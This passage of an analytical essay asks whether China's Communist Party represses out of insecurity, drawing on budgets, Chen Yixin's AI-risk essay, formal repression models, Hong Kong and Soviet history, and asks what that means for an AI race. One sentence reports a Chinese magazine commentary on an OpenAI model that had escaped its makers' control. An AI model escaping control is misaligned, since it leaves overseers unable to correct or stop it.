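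That principle makes official alarm hard to interpret. If Party doctrine requires officials to worry, a worried article by one of them is only weak evidence that anything in particular has frightened its author. The principle also gives officials a standing reason to keep controls in calm times, which weakens the insecurity reading's prediction that controls should ease when danger passes.

Beijing objects when other governments think this way. Xinhua reported that Xi, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, urged countries to oppose both stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above another's.

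### What the security budget buys

Budgets might be a better guide than doctrine, because money spent on police can't be spent on anything else. In a 2018 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Adrian Zenz put China's domestic security spending at 1.24 trillion yuan in 2017, or 6.1% of all government spending. That was about 19% more than the official defence budget.

But the category is very broad. It includes the armed police, ordinary police, state security, prosecutors, courts, prisons, drug rehabilitation and anti-smuggling police. Every country pays for most of these things, and spending on divorce courts, for example, doesn't show that the leaders fear an uprising. Zenz notes that the category also leaves out other costs of control, including a good deal of spending on surveillance technology and urban management.

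The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks military spending, estimates that China spends well above its official defence budget. By its estimates, defence spending already exceeded domestic security spending in 2017. Even on the official figures, defence had roughly caught up by the early 2020s. Sheena Greitens also argues in *Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity* (2017) that domestic security spending grew broadly in line with the rest of the budget up to 2012, and that it is not unusual for a country to spend more on domestic security than on defence.

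So we can learn little about fear from the national totals, but more from changes in particular places. Zenz found that Xinjiang's domestic security spending rose by 93% in 2017, the year that mass detention began. This fits the insecurity reading, but the spending was part of the crackdown, so the two should hardly count as separate evidence.

### Chen Yixin's essay on AI

On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Chen published a long essay on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Caixin reported it that evening. Foreign newspapers presented it as a confession that AI could bring down the Party. David Cowhig (2026) translated the title and opening. The title calls for both the orderly development of AI and a "strong security barrier" for it.

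Chen starts by calling AI the main arena of global technological competition, then goes through eight points of guidance from Xi. The part that drew attention is a list of six risks, which the Chinese finance site JRJ carried:

| Risk | What Chen describes |
|---|---|
| Political security | "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-written posts and fake accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict |
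| Cyberattacks | Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it faster and cheaper to find and exploit flaws in software |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products |
| Unequal development | Certain countries hold others back with export controls, technical standards and closed models |
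| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, misused personal data and automated decisions cause problems faster than the law can deal with them |
| War | Armies with better algorithms can see, decide and strike more precisely, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

The boldest account of this was The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026), which ran under a line stating that AI could end Communist Party rule and described how a fake video of Xi might spread instantly and cause turmoil. Chen's six risks include neither the prediction nor the fake video. He wrote that hostile forces were abusing generative AI to wage a war of opinion against China, and that this directly threatened its "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (translated in Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models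 in cyber threat warning*).

Martin's article attributes the threat to AI itself. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) attributes it to hostile use of AI, which is closer to Chen's original Chinese. However, Chen described a threat that already exists, rather than one that could arise.

The headlines had some basis, because Party writers define political security as the safety of the Party's leadership. A threat to one is therefore a threat to the other, as Cowhig makes explicit in introducing the translation. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, also takes the essay as a sign that the Party worries mainly about keeping control of politics. But a threat to political security can fall far short of ending Party rule.

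The Straits Times' opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that Chen does not mention human extinction. His six risks don't include losing control of AI either. Chen runs an intelligence service, and he wrote mostly about its work. Beijing has addressed that danger elsewhere. Martin reports that a day after the essay came out, the internet regulator issued a framework that names loss of control as a core risk. Xi had said in July that AI must always remain under human control, and the magazine that published Chen also ran a commentary on an OpenAI model that had escaped its makers' control.

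His proposals are also what one would expect from the head of such a service. Chen wants stricter security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, new laws, and more research on chips and software, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), but he does not want China to slow down.

The essay is weak evidence about the Party's motives. Doctrine already obliged Chen to put political security first, and the monitoring he asks for would expand the work of his own ministry, so he could have written the same list under either reading. It's more revealing that four of the six risks mainly concern what other countries might do to China with AI, through hacking, spying, export controls or war. Chen seems to fear falling behind at least as much as he fears rumours, and the race proponents he was answering, knowingly or not, likewise fear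 falling behind China.

### Twelve thousand articles

A fearful party might still have modest aims abroad. The best-known recent case for this is *What Does China Want?*, which David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan published in *International Security* in 2025. They argue that China is a status quo power with old, limited claims, and they reject the common view that it wants to replace the United States as the world's dominant power. In their account, China cares mainly about the stability of its regime, its borders and its foreign trade. Its main concerns are Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, which they say the rest of the region already accepts as parts of China.

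The three scholars searched about 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches for three expressions, tracking how often each appeared and what it referred to. Western analysts often cite two of them, "struggle" and "the East is rising and the West is declining", as signs of ambition. The third is an assurance that China has no intention of replacing the United States. The scholars found that the texts were much more concerned with China's own affairs than with the outside world. Xi's "struggle", for instance, is often against problems at home.

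The main difficulty is that most of these texts are public. A government that planned to displace the United States would have strong reason to deny it, so the assurances are almost no evidence of its intentions. The other two expressions are better evidence, because the Party also uses its publications to instruct its roughly 100 million members, and it would struggle to direct that many people towards a goal it never mentioned. But the leaders gave important instructions in secret in Document No. 9, and a search for three phrases can miss ambitions that leaders express in other words. In 2017, for example, Xi told the Party congress that China was moving closer to the centre of the world stage.

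What counts as "limited" also depends on one's perspective. About 23 million people live in Taiwan under a government they elected. Many countries recognise Beijing or acknowledge its claim to the island, but that does not mean they approve of taking it by force. China also claims most of the South China Sea, which several of its neighbours dispute. Race proponents could accept every finding in the article and still fear for Taiwan. It is harder to argue from these claims that China would seek military domination of democracies in general, especially as it has settled many of its land border disputes by compromise.

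### Doshi's long game

Rush Doshi draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Long Game* (2021). Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argues that since the end of the Cold War China has pursued a strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally. He also uses Chinese texts, but relies more on leaders' collected speeches, memoirs and Party documents intended for officials. He then checks whether China's military, political and economic behaviour changed when the language did.

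He finds three periods in China's strategy. After the Tiananmen protests, the 1991 Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, China's leaders saw the United States as their main threat and tried to weaken its power over them. They followed Deng's advice to hide their capabilities and bide their time. The navy put its money into mines, submarines and missiles that could keep American ships away. After the financial crisis of 2008, the leaders thought America had weakened, and they began to build influence in Asia by acquiring aircraft carriers and founding a development bank. From about 2016, after Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's election, they extended the effort to the rest of the world.

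Doshi improves on Kang and colleagues by using behaviour as a check, since building aircraft carriers costs far more than publishing slogans. But most rising powers have built navies and banks, including some that wanted only to protect their trade. Anyone choosing quotations from thousands of documents can also easily find a plan in hindsight. Doshi's three periods could equally describe a government that had no fixed goal and did more as it grew richer.

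The two works disagree more about the international rank China seeks than about repression. Displacing the United States as the leading power would mean taking over alliances, markets and institutions. It would not necessarily mean governing Americans or deciding what they may read, just as American leadership has not meant doing so to the French. So even if Doshi is right, inferring the Party's conduct abroad from its motives at home needs further support.

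The Party's pressure on foreigners might raise someone's estimate of the probability that it wants to control other countries from 20% to 24%. If official writing has a 70% chance of being as inward-looking as Kang and colleagues found when the Party wants such control, and a 90% chance when it doesn't, their finding should lower that estimate to about 20%. If the chances of seeing Doshi's pattern are reversed, at 90% and 70%, it should raise the estimate back to about 24%. These numbers are invented, but it seems right that neither work should change anyone's mind by much.

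### How fear can lead outward

Fear is part of Doshi's account of an ambitious Party as well as Kang and colleagues' account of a frightened one. The events of 1989 to 1991 convinced China's leaders that American power endangered their rule, and Doshi thinks their effort to displace that power grew out of this fear. But the Party's fear does not determine how far it will go.

Document No. 9 suggests why a frightened Party might care how other countries govern themselves. Free societies publish what Chinese censors delete, shelter exiles, and show that people can live well without one-party rule. Taiwan does this in Chinese, so people in China can understand it without a translator. These countries can threaten the Party without intending any harm to China. *China's Threat to Global Democracy* makes a similar argument about the Party's wish for a world safe for autocracy.

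Such worries have helped lead other governments to send armies abroad, even when they weren't seeking new territory for its own sake. In 1849 Tsar Nicholas I sent a Russian army to crush a revolution in Hungary, partly because he feared it would spread to Poland. In 1968 the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, whose Communist leaders had ended censorship, partly because it feared the example would unsettle Soviet Ukraine next door.

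The Party has so far helped friendly autocrats, which is much less than overthrowing democracies. At a summit in Uzbekistan in September 2022, Xi urged Russia and the Central Asian states to help one another prevent "colour revolutions", the Party's usual term for popular uprisings that it blames on the West. The Party can also block foreign ideas at the border with internet filters and censorship, which is easier than suppressing them abroad. As long as that works, it has little need to silence foreign newspapers.

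Fear also holds the Party back. The Tsar and the Soviet Union attacked weaker neighbours but did not try to remove the governments of Britain or the United States. The Party's first concern is staying in power, and autocrats who lose wars often lose office, so a war with a nuclear-armed rival would be a reckless way to seek safety. A decisive lead in AI could make such a confrontation less dangerous and remove much of the Party's reason for caution. But it could also make foreign newspapers, exiles and elected governments much less of a threat to the Party, which would then have less to gain from attacking them.

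## Whether a regime that felt secure would repress less

If a decisive lead in AI made foreign critics harmless to the Party, it could make domestic critics harmless too. If the Party represses people because it fears losing power, it would then have much less reason to repress anyone. This explanation therefore offers some hope about how the Party would rule with superintelligent AI.

### The hopeful argument

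A government needs to rule harshly only if it fears losing power. Superintelligent AI could make it common knowledge that nobody can overthrow the Party, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. Calls to protest would then be much less dangerous to the Party, because nobody would expect them to lead to anything. Tiny drones might incapacitate anyone who attempted serious violence, so police would have less need to look for disloyal thoughts beforehand. The Party might forbid violent rebellion and little else, and people in China could end up speaking more freely than they do now.

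Even people who find it plausible that a secure regime would repress less have doubts. Entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control, and freedom of speech is worth less if nothing anyone says can change how the country is run. Less repression also wouldn't mean democracy, since one person or a small group would still hold nearly all the power.

The idea that a secure regime would repress less assumes that fear is the main motive for repression. Leaders who value obedience or a uniform national culture for its own sake would still want it when they were safe. Leaders who repress out of fear would have to recognize that they were safe, which may be hard in a Party whose doctrine is that officials should stay vigilant in calm times.

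### Safety that depends on repression

A regime can be safe because it stops its opponents from organising, or because they could not win even if they organised. Only the second gives it a reason to repress less. The model of preventive repression in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) helps show why.

In the model, a government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, and an opposition group chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. S(r) is the probability that the government stops the group from organising at all. G(p) is the probability that the group brings the government down if it does organise. So:

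chance that the government falls = [1 − S(r)] × G(p)

The government tries to keep this number low and the opposition tries to raise it, and both use resources in doing so. Digital technology lets each side use fewer, because phones help protesters coordinate and help police track them.

In Dragu and Lupu's model, the government adds repression until the downside of a little more would match the benefit of the extra safety. It therefore represses more when it expects more organising, while the opposition organises less when it expects more repression. Better technology always increases repression in the model, because it makes repression easier and any help it gives the opposition is another reason for the government to repress. The result holds whether technology helps only the government or only the opposition.

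In their worked example, S(r) = r and G(p) = p, and the two sides' costs are r²/2t and p²/2t, where t is the level of technology. The solution is r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²), which gives these values:

| Technology (t) | Chance of stopping the opposition | Opposition effort | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
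| 3 | 90% | 0.30 | 3% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.10 | 0.1% |

The units of t are arbitrary, but early improvements in technology put the government in more danger and later ones make it very safe. The government is safest when it represses most, and it can't repress less without putting itself back in danger.

The government in this model cares only about staying in power and the cost of doing so. It doesn't value control for its own sake, so it fits the insecurity reading exactly. Yet it represses more whenever technology makes repression cheaper, as the unlimited-control reading predicts. The spread of cheap surveillance across China is therefore weaker evidence for unlimited control than it seems.

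Dragu and Lupu do not examine the other kind of safety, in which even an organised revolt would seldom succeed. The example can represent it if G(p) = gp, where g is below 1. The solution becomes r = (tg)²/(1 + (tg)²). If t is 3 and g is 1, the government stops the opposition 90% of the time and has a 3% chance of falling, as before. If g drops to 0.1, it stops the opposition only 8% of the time and has a 2.5% chance of falling. The two governments are about equally safe, but the first represses far more.

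The hopeful argument is about governments with a low g, meaning that revolts against them are less effective. However, strong AI would probably make repression easier and revolts less likely to succeed. In the example, repression depends only on t, the level of repression technology, multiplied by g, so a tenfold improvement in technology and a tenfold drop in the effectiveness of revolts would cancel out. Repression would decline only if the effectiveness of revolts fell by a larger factor than the technology improved.

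The model leaves out backlash. In it, more repression always discourages the opposition and never makes it angrier. But in China, anger at the lockdowns helped end zero-COVID. A government that expected a backlash would have some reason to repress less, at least until it was strong enough to ignore one.

In *The Authoritarian Wager*, Slantchev and Matush (2019) also model the regime's supporters, who have little reason to take risks for the regime if they think it is safe. A ruler who cannot repress enough to deter most opponents may therefore do better to allow protests and bet that the danger will bring supporters out to defend the regime. Slantchev and Matush use this to explain why Eastern Europe's communist governments let protests grow in 1989, even though many of their security forces still obeyed orders. In the model, rulers who can repress fully don't need this gamble, and they create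 despotic regimes. On this account, political openings come from rulers of middling strength, and AI that strengthened the Party would make an opening less likely.

### Danger from the security services

Rulers also have reason to fear the people who do the repressing. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) models a ruler who relies on a security agency with interests of its own. The agency can use political influence to take some of the benefits of power from the ruler, or it can enrich itself through corruption that does not reduce the ruler's share. In the model, both the ruler and the agency do better when corruption is impossible, and the ruler is more likely to stay in power.

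A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose power is worth R to the ruler, and the agency can claim a share, a, of that value while the ruler survives. If the agency's hard work raises the ruler's chance of survival by d, that work is worth d × aR to the agency. Bribes it can collect without doing the work give it no such incentive, and collecting them takes time.

The result assumes that political influence harms the ruler and corruption does not. More basically, it assumes that the ruler needs the agency. As long as that is true, a Party with nothing to fear from crowds would still have to watch its own police, generals and officials, and might go on purging them. The agencies would also have a reason to keep finding threats, because their budgets and influence depend on it.

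Even a cut in the security budget might not mean that the Party was repressing less. *Strength in Numbers* (Dragu and Gieczewski 2024) presents a later model in which higher security spending can go with weaker repressive capacity when corruption is bad. Lower spending might therefore reflect a more effective security service.

### How other dictatorships respond to threats

Slantchev and Matush note that governments respond to open challenges with force so regularly that political scientists call the pattern the "law of coercive responsiveness". This supports the idea that threats drive repression, but the pattern is weaker in states that try to prevent protest before it starts. Ritter and Conrad's *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016) tested the pattern using rainfall in African provinces and American states, much as Beraja and colleagues used weather to study police purchases in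 China. It found that dissent had no significant effect on how much repression followed where governments repressed preventively.

The force that police use on the streets of such a state is therefore a poor guide to how threatened its leaders feel. Quiet streets are not much better, because they may result from heavy prevention. In the model in *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022), preventive repression makes protest harder to predict, because police block the protests they foresee and the ones that still happen are those they didn't expect.

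*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) tracks dictatorships from 2001 to 2017 using an index that combines experts' ratings of six digital practices, including internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring. When a regime's score rose by one point, a little more than a standard deviation, the probability of any anti-government protest in the next year, which averaged 58%, fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The number of protests fell by roughly 6% to 10%. In Cambodia, where the government stepped up digital repression after a disputed election in 2013, protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017.

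The regimes that Frantz and colleagues studied did not repress less as protest became less likely. Increases in digital repression tended to go with increases in torture and political killings, and the researchers found no sign that the violence came first. They think digital tools help the police identify the people they most want to silence. This counts against the argument that a regime that felt secure would repress less, though a new threat could have led a regime to increase both kinds of repression at once.

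It is also unclear whether digital repression made these regimes any safer. Dictatorships that scored one point higher were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, when the average risk was 3.7%. If that effect were real, it would cut the average regime's annual risk to 2.4% and raise its chance of lasting 25 years from 39% to 54%. But only 41 regimes collapsed in the period, and the result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. Regimes that increased their own digital repression over time were not measurably less likely to collapse. No regime in the study was close to the certainty of survival that the hopeful argument assumes, so the study can't rule out that such certainty would lead a regime to repress less.

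### Hong Kong after its opposition was broken

Hong Kong is a closer test, because Beijing broke an organised opposition there and then had to decide how much control to keep. After a year of protests and unrest, it imposed a national security law in June 2020, bypassing the city's legislature. The law covers subversion, secession, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. Defendants face handpicked judges and up to life in prison, and courts rarely grant them bail, according to Hong Kong Free Press.

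Hong Kong's opposition collapsed. In November 2024 a court jailed 45 prominent democrats for four to ten years over an unofficial primary election. More than 60 civil society groups, including unions, parties and news organisations, have disbanded since 2020, according to Reuters' *Awaiting Justice*.

Political arrests then fell steeply. Kern (2025), in *Political arrests in Hong Kong in 2025 more than double*, counts 10,202 in 2019 and 2020 together, 293 in 2021 and 31 in 2024, followed by at least 82 in 2025. Kern openly sides with the opposition and includes arrests for ordinary offences when the arrests appear politically motivated. But the decline is so large that counts based on a stricter definition would still fall steeply.

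National security arrests, which the government counts itself, fell much less. There were 291 by April 2024, according to Radio Free Asia's *Hong Kong arrests 291 for endangering national security in past 4 years*, or about 6.5 a month. Human Rights Watch gives a total of 401 in June 2026, which works out at 4.2 a month since April 2024. The Standard's *Hong Kong marks six years of National Security Law with 394 arrests* cites figures from China's Ministry of State Security showing that prosecutors had charged 208 people and courts had convicted 180 by early April 2026.

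Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, says the national security law targets only a "very small number" of people. On its fifth anniversary, he compared about 66 national security arrests a year with some 30,000 arrests for all offences, or about 0.2%, The Standard reported. But arrests can also be low because people have learned what to avoid.

Meanwhile, the authorities' legal powers have kept growing. Hong Kong passed a second security law in March 2024. In March 2026 the government gave police the power to demand suspects' device passwords. In June it bypassed the legislature to let the city's leader designate any criminal act a national security case. That designation removes the ordinary right to bail. Human Rights Watch describes these changes and says officials now treat national security as a permanent principle of government rather than an exceptional response to the 2019 protests.

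The targets have become less threatening too. After a fire killed at least 161 people at a housing complex in November 2025, police arrested Miles Kwan, a 24-year-old student who had started a petition for an independent inquiry. Prosecutors took the owner of an independent bookshop to court for running an unregistered school, because the shop had hosted a Spanish class.

A Party that repressed only as much as the immediate danger required should have begun to ease off by about 2023. But the petition gathered thousands of signatures at a time of public anger, and leaders who remembered 2019 could have seen it as the start of something larger. They may also believe that the controls produced the calm, as they believe about Xinjiang. In that case the Party's security in Hong Kong is the kind that depends on repression, and the hopeful argument would not predict relaxation there.

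Suppose the probability of extending the controls in this way was 0.7 under the unlimited-control reading and 0.5 under the insecurity reading. The likelihood ratio would be 1.4, which would raise a 50% belief in the unlimited-control reading to 58%. Someone who has already accounted for the controls that remained in Xinjiang should update less, because the same leaders made both decisions under the same doctrine.

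### The Soviet Union after Stalin

The Soviet Union is the best historical example for the hopeful argument that a regime that felt secure would repress less. In 1937 and 1938 alone, Stalin's secret police shot about 680,000 people. Within weeks of his death in March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, mostly people with short sentences. After Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes to a closed session of the party congress in 1956, the government released most of the remaining political prisoners. The Soviet state never again executed people on Stalin's scale. In 1962 a Soviet magazine published Alexander Solzhenitsyn's novel about a day in a labour camp.

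The regime's security may have made this easier. It had won the Second World War, it tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, and Stalin had left it with almost no organised opposition in Russia. But the new leaders had other reasons to reduce the terror. Stalin had killed many of his own colleagues, and the survivors wanted to make sure nobody could do the same to them. The camps were expensive, and prisoners in several of them rebelled in 1953 and 1954. The thaw also followed a change of ruler, so it may show how unusual Stalin was rather than how dictatorships behave when they are secure.

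The Soviet Communist Party kept its monopoly on power and its control of the press and the courts. It still used force against people who organised. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and shot striking workers in the Russian city of Novocherkassk in 1962.

More often, the secret police, by then called the KGB, tried to prevent trouble by summoning people for a warning talk, a practice they called prophylaxis. By the KGB's own figures, it warned more than 120,000 people between 1967 and 1974, about 25 for each person prosecuted for a state crime. Dissidents went on circulating banned writing through the 1970s but never came close to threatening the party, so Slantchev and Matush overstate slightly when they write that repression stamped out the dissident movement in the 1960s and kept the country quiet for over 25 years.

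### Why a milder regime could still be permanent

State violence can fall because the government has become better at preventing organised opposition. Dragu and Lupu point out that the worst violence tends to come after people have mobilised, so a government that stops them from mobilising will use less violence without making anyone freer. Hong Kong's streets were far calmer in 2025 than in 2019, but its residents had lost most of their power to publish, organise and vote against the government. Soviet citizens were much safer and somewhat freer in 1965 than in 1937, but they still could not vote the party out.

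Soviet leaders could also take back the freedoms they had granted. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and in 1966 a court sent two writers to labour camps for publishing satirical fiction abroad. Twenty years later, Mikhail Gorbachev loosened the controls much further and the party lost power. Xi took that as a warning. The strongest point in favour of the argument that a secure regime would repress less is that relaxing controls is dangerous for a party that can still fall, and AI that made it impossible to overthrow would remove that danger.

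The same AI would leave people with no way to resist if a later leader decided to be cruel. They would have only the freedoms the leadership allowed, for as long as it allowed them. If the hopeful argument is right, race proponents who mainly fear mass cruelty should worry somewhat less about a China with superintelligent AI. Those who mainly fear permanent entrenchment have no such reason to worry less, because the argument starts from the premise that the regime is already entrenched.

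## Judging a rival's intentions from its behaviour at home

People in other countries mostly want to know whether a China with superintelligent AI would threaten them. One objection to Amodei's argument is that they can't learn this from how the Party treats its citizens, because authoritarianism is an internal feature of a country and a government can repress its own people without endangering other countries. On this view, race proponents should ask whether China is aggressive, especially since Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression.

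Some historical cases support the objection. Enver Hoxha's Albania was one of the most repressive states in Europe and invaded no other country. Britain and France had elected parliaments and fairly free newspapers in the late nineteenth century, while they were conquering much of Africa. But these cases show only that a state can be repressive at home without being aggressive abroad, or the reverse. Repressive governments might still be more aggressive on average, and the Party's pursuit of exiles shows that it also represses people outside China.

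### Suspicion and costly signals

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit ambiguous evidence to what they already believe. A government that expects hostility will therefore tend to see it. Weapons make this worse, because most are useful for attack as well as defence. In what scholars call the security dilemma, one country arms out of fear, its neighbour feels threatened and arms too, and each takes the other's build-up as proof that it was right to worry.

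An AI race could work in the same way. Washington restricts chip sales to protect its lead, Beijing concludes that America wants to hold China down and spends more on its own chips, and Washington takes the spending as a bid for dominance. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics said that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the lead became durable, if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Either action could start a war, even if China acted out of fear.

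Suspicion is sometimes correct. British concessions to Germany in the 1930s failed because Hitler wanted much more than security. Governments therefore need a way to tell a frightened rival from an aggressive one.

Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser, two scholars of international relations, argue that costly signals can help. An aggressive government will promise peace as readily as a peaceful one, because the promise requires no sacrifice. It may also be willing to make some sacrifice to win trust, because it may gain more from being trusted if its neighbours are then unprepared. A useful signal therefore requires a sacrifice that an aggressive government would be unwilling to make.

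If trust is worth 10 units to a peaceful state and 15 to an aggressive one, three gestures might compare like this:

| Gesture | Cost if peaceful | Cost if aggressive | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising not to attack | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Paying for a neighbour's new railway | 5 | 5 | Both |
| Scrapping the forces needed for an invasion | 5 | 20 | Only the peaceful state |

The railway costs a peaceful state as much as scrapping its invasion forces, but a rival learns nothing about the state's intentions from it. In practice governments are less predictable than this, so even a good signal can make a rival more confident about those intentions but not certain.

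The same test applies to repression. The camps in Xinjiang cost China money and damaged its reputation, but they would be evidence of plans for other countries only if those losses would have deterred a government without such plans. A government with no aims beyond its borders could still have built the camps to keep control of Xinjiang, so their likelihood ratio as evidence of foreign aims is close to 1.

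Autocracy makes it harder for a government to reassure other countries. Some scholars think democratic institutions signal peaceful intent, because elections and open debate make it harder to prepare secretly for war. China can't offer that reassurance. Other countries therefore have good reason to be uncertain about its intentions, but a party that fears losing power would refuse free elections whatever it wanted abroad.

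### How leaders read Moscow and Berlin

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) tests whether governments judge rivals by costly signals. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports about three cases: American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency, American views of it during Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany. Yarhi-Milo asked what evidence people relied on, not whether they were right.

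Carter's advisers drew different conclusions about Soviet intentions from the same actions. The Soviet Union intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980, mostly covertly or at a low level. By early 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was convinced that Moscow had an expansionist "grand design". Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought it was taking opportunities as they came up. Even after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Vance believed their main motive was defensive.

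Carter wavered between the two until the invasion changed his mind. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier and thought they understood each other. After the invasion, Brezhnev told him that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter took as an insult to his intelligence. Yarhi-Milo attributes his change of view partly to feeling personally betrayed, and not just to the losses Moscow accepted by invading.

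Reagan, by contrast, came to see the Soviet Union as less hostile. He had called it an "evil empire", but in 1988 he said the phrase belonged to another era. Mikhail Gorbachev had taken several steps that required sacrifice and should have reassured Washington, and Reagan found them convincing partly because of his private meetings with Gorbachev. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, saw the same steps but did not change his view of the Soviet Union while in office.

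American intelligence agencies in the late 1970s relied on a different kind of evidence, Soviet military strength. They disagreed about Soviet intentions, but all of them argued mainly from the size and power of Soviet forces. They had spent years counting missiles and were good at it. Their reasoning was sometimes circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future forces, then used those estimates to judge intentions.

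British leaders in the 1930s gave considerable weight to Hitler's private assurances, while their military chiefs counted German divisions. Both were poor guides to what Germany would do. In April 1938 the chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war came in September 1939.

These cases help explain why people disagree so much about what Xinjiang means. Yarhi-Milo finds that leaders choose evidence according to their own theories of how a rival's behaviour relates to its character. Someone who already thinks that cruelty at home leads to aggression will treat the camps as a warning, while someone who doesn't will treat them as a domestic crime. More facts about the camps won't settle this disagreement. Leaders also give too much weight to vivid information, so they are likely to be influenced more by photographs of prisoners than by a border treaty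 with Tajikistan.

### Whether anyone can know

Some scholars doubt that governments can learn much about a rival's intentions from any evidence. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argues that great powers have to assume the worst about one another, and that how aggressive a state can be depends essentially on its power.

Sebastian Rosato applies a similar view to China in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), a policy brief from International Security. A few people at the top know a country's plans for using force, and they can keep those plans secret or lie about them. Historians with full access to the archives still argue over whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or dominance. Rosato thinks that knowing the answer might not help much, because a state that wants only security may plan to get it by eliminating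 its rivals. Past behaviour is a good guide only if the same leader still has the same goals in the same circumstances, and intentions can change with new leaders, shifts in power or new technology.

If Rosato is right, repression in Xinjiang reveals almost nothing about China's plans abroad, and the modest foreign aims that Kang, Wong and Chan found in Chinese texts offer little reassurance. Race proponents could still want a lead, because what China could do would matter more than what it wanted. But that isn't the argument they usually make, and it would apply equally to a democratic China and give Beijing the same reason to fear an American lead.

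*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) replies to the longer, academic version of Rosato's argument. One problem with his argument is that governments don't need to be certain of a rival's intentions. If Washington thinks the chance that a rival plans an attack is 10% instead of 50%, it can sensibly spend less on preparing for one. The United States can't observe British leaders' private thoughts, but it doesn't plan its defences around Britain's nuclear submarines.

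Rosato answers such examples in a later book, which argues that great powers mistrusted each other and competed for advantage even in periods that historians remember as friendly, including the end of the Cold War. That seems right about caution in general but fits badly with how far Reagan changed his mind about Moscow. Emma Ashford takes a more moderate position in *Revisionist states are the cause of great-power competition* (2021), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Ashford finds remarkably little evidence for the assumption in the title and considers China's intentions an open question.

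Rosato's point about technology is harder to answer. Governments plan around what they can do, and superintelligent AI would change what they can do more than any weapon of the past century. Chinese leaders may have no plan to dominate distant democracies today because they lack the means. Even if they are truthful about that now, they could form such a plan later.

### Repressive states and disputes abroad

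Several statistical studies have looked for a link between repression at home and conflict abroad, and most have found one. *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001* (Caprioli and Trumbore, 2006) scored states on discrimination against ethnic groups and women and on abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. States with bad records were more likely than others to become involved in militarised disputes (those in which a government threatens, displays or uses force) and in violent disputes specifically. According to *The Constructivist Peace* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, this held even when the researchers controlled for whether a state was democratic.

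The post also describes a study by David Sobek, Rodwan Abouharb and Christopher Ingram, who found that states with good human rights records were more peaceful towards one another, whether or not they were democracies. In a 2004 law article, Burke-White examined aggressive uses of force after the Cold War and suggested that they correlated with repression at home.

The largest estimate comes from a study of territorial claims. *Rogue states and territorial disputes* (Mitchell and Trumbore, 2014) used a similar definition of a rogue state, based on how it treats its own people, and found that rogue status raised the chance of a claim by as much as 500%, or up to six times the original chance. But new claims are rare. If two countries had a 0.5% chance of a new claim in a given year, a 500% increase would bring it to 3%.

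Given these correlations, the objection that autocracy is only a domestic trait is too strong, but they don't show that repression or the motives behind it cause aggression. A government in a dangerous dispute may start arresting people it suspects of helping the enemy, so conflict can cause repression. A civil war can cause both repression and conflict with a neighbour, because the government attacks its own people while rebels cross the border. Being involved in a dispute also doesn't mean that a government started it. China is a major power with 14 land neighbours, and any government in its position would have many disputes.

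Timothy Peterson and Leah Graham, whose work the Duck of Minerva post discusses, found an "abusers' peace", in which two countries that abused human rights were more peaceful towards each other than an abuser and a country with a good record. Pairs that both respected human rights were the most peaceful. This predicts friction between China and democracies but doesn't show which side would cause it. All these studies depend on imperfect measures of human rights, and most militarised disputes fall far short of an attempt to rule another country.

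If harsh repression is twice as likely in a state with aggressive aims as in one without them, someone who sees a 10% chance that a state has such aims should raise it to about 18% on learning that the state is harshly repressive. But nearly everyone who has an opinion about China already knows that it is repressive and has allowed for it, so they shouldn't count it again. China's own behaviour towards its neighbours is better evidence of its aims than the average behaviour of repressive states.

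### Why China gave up land

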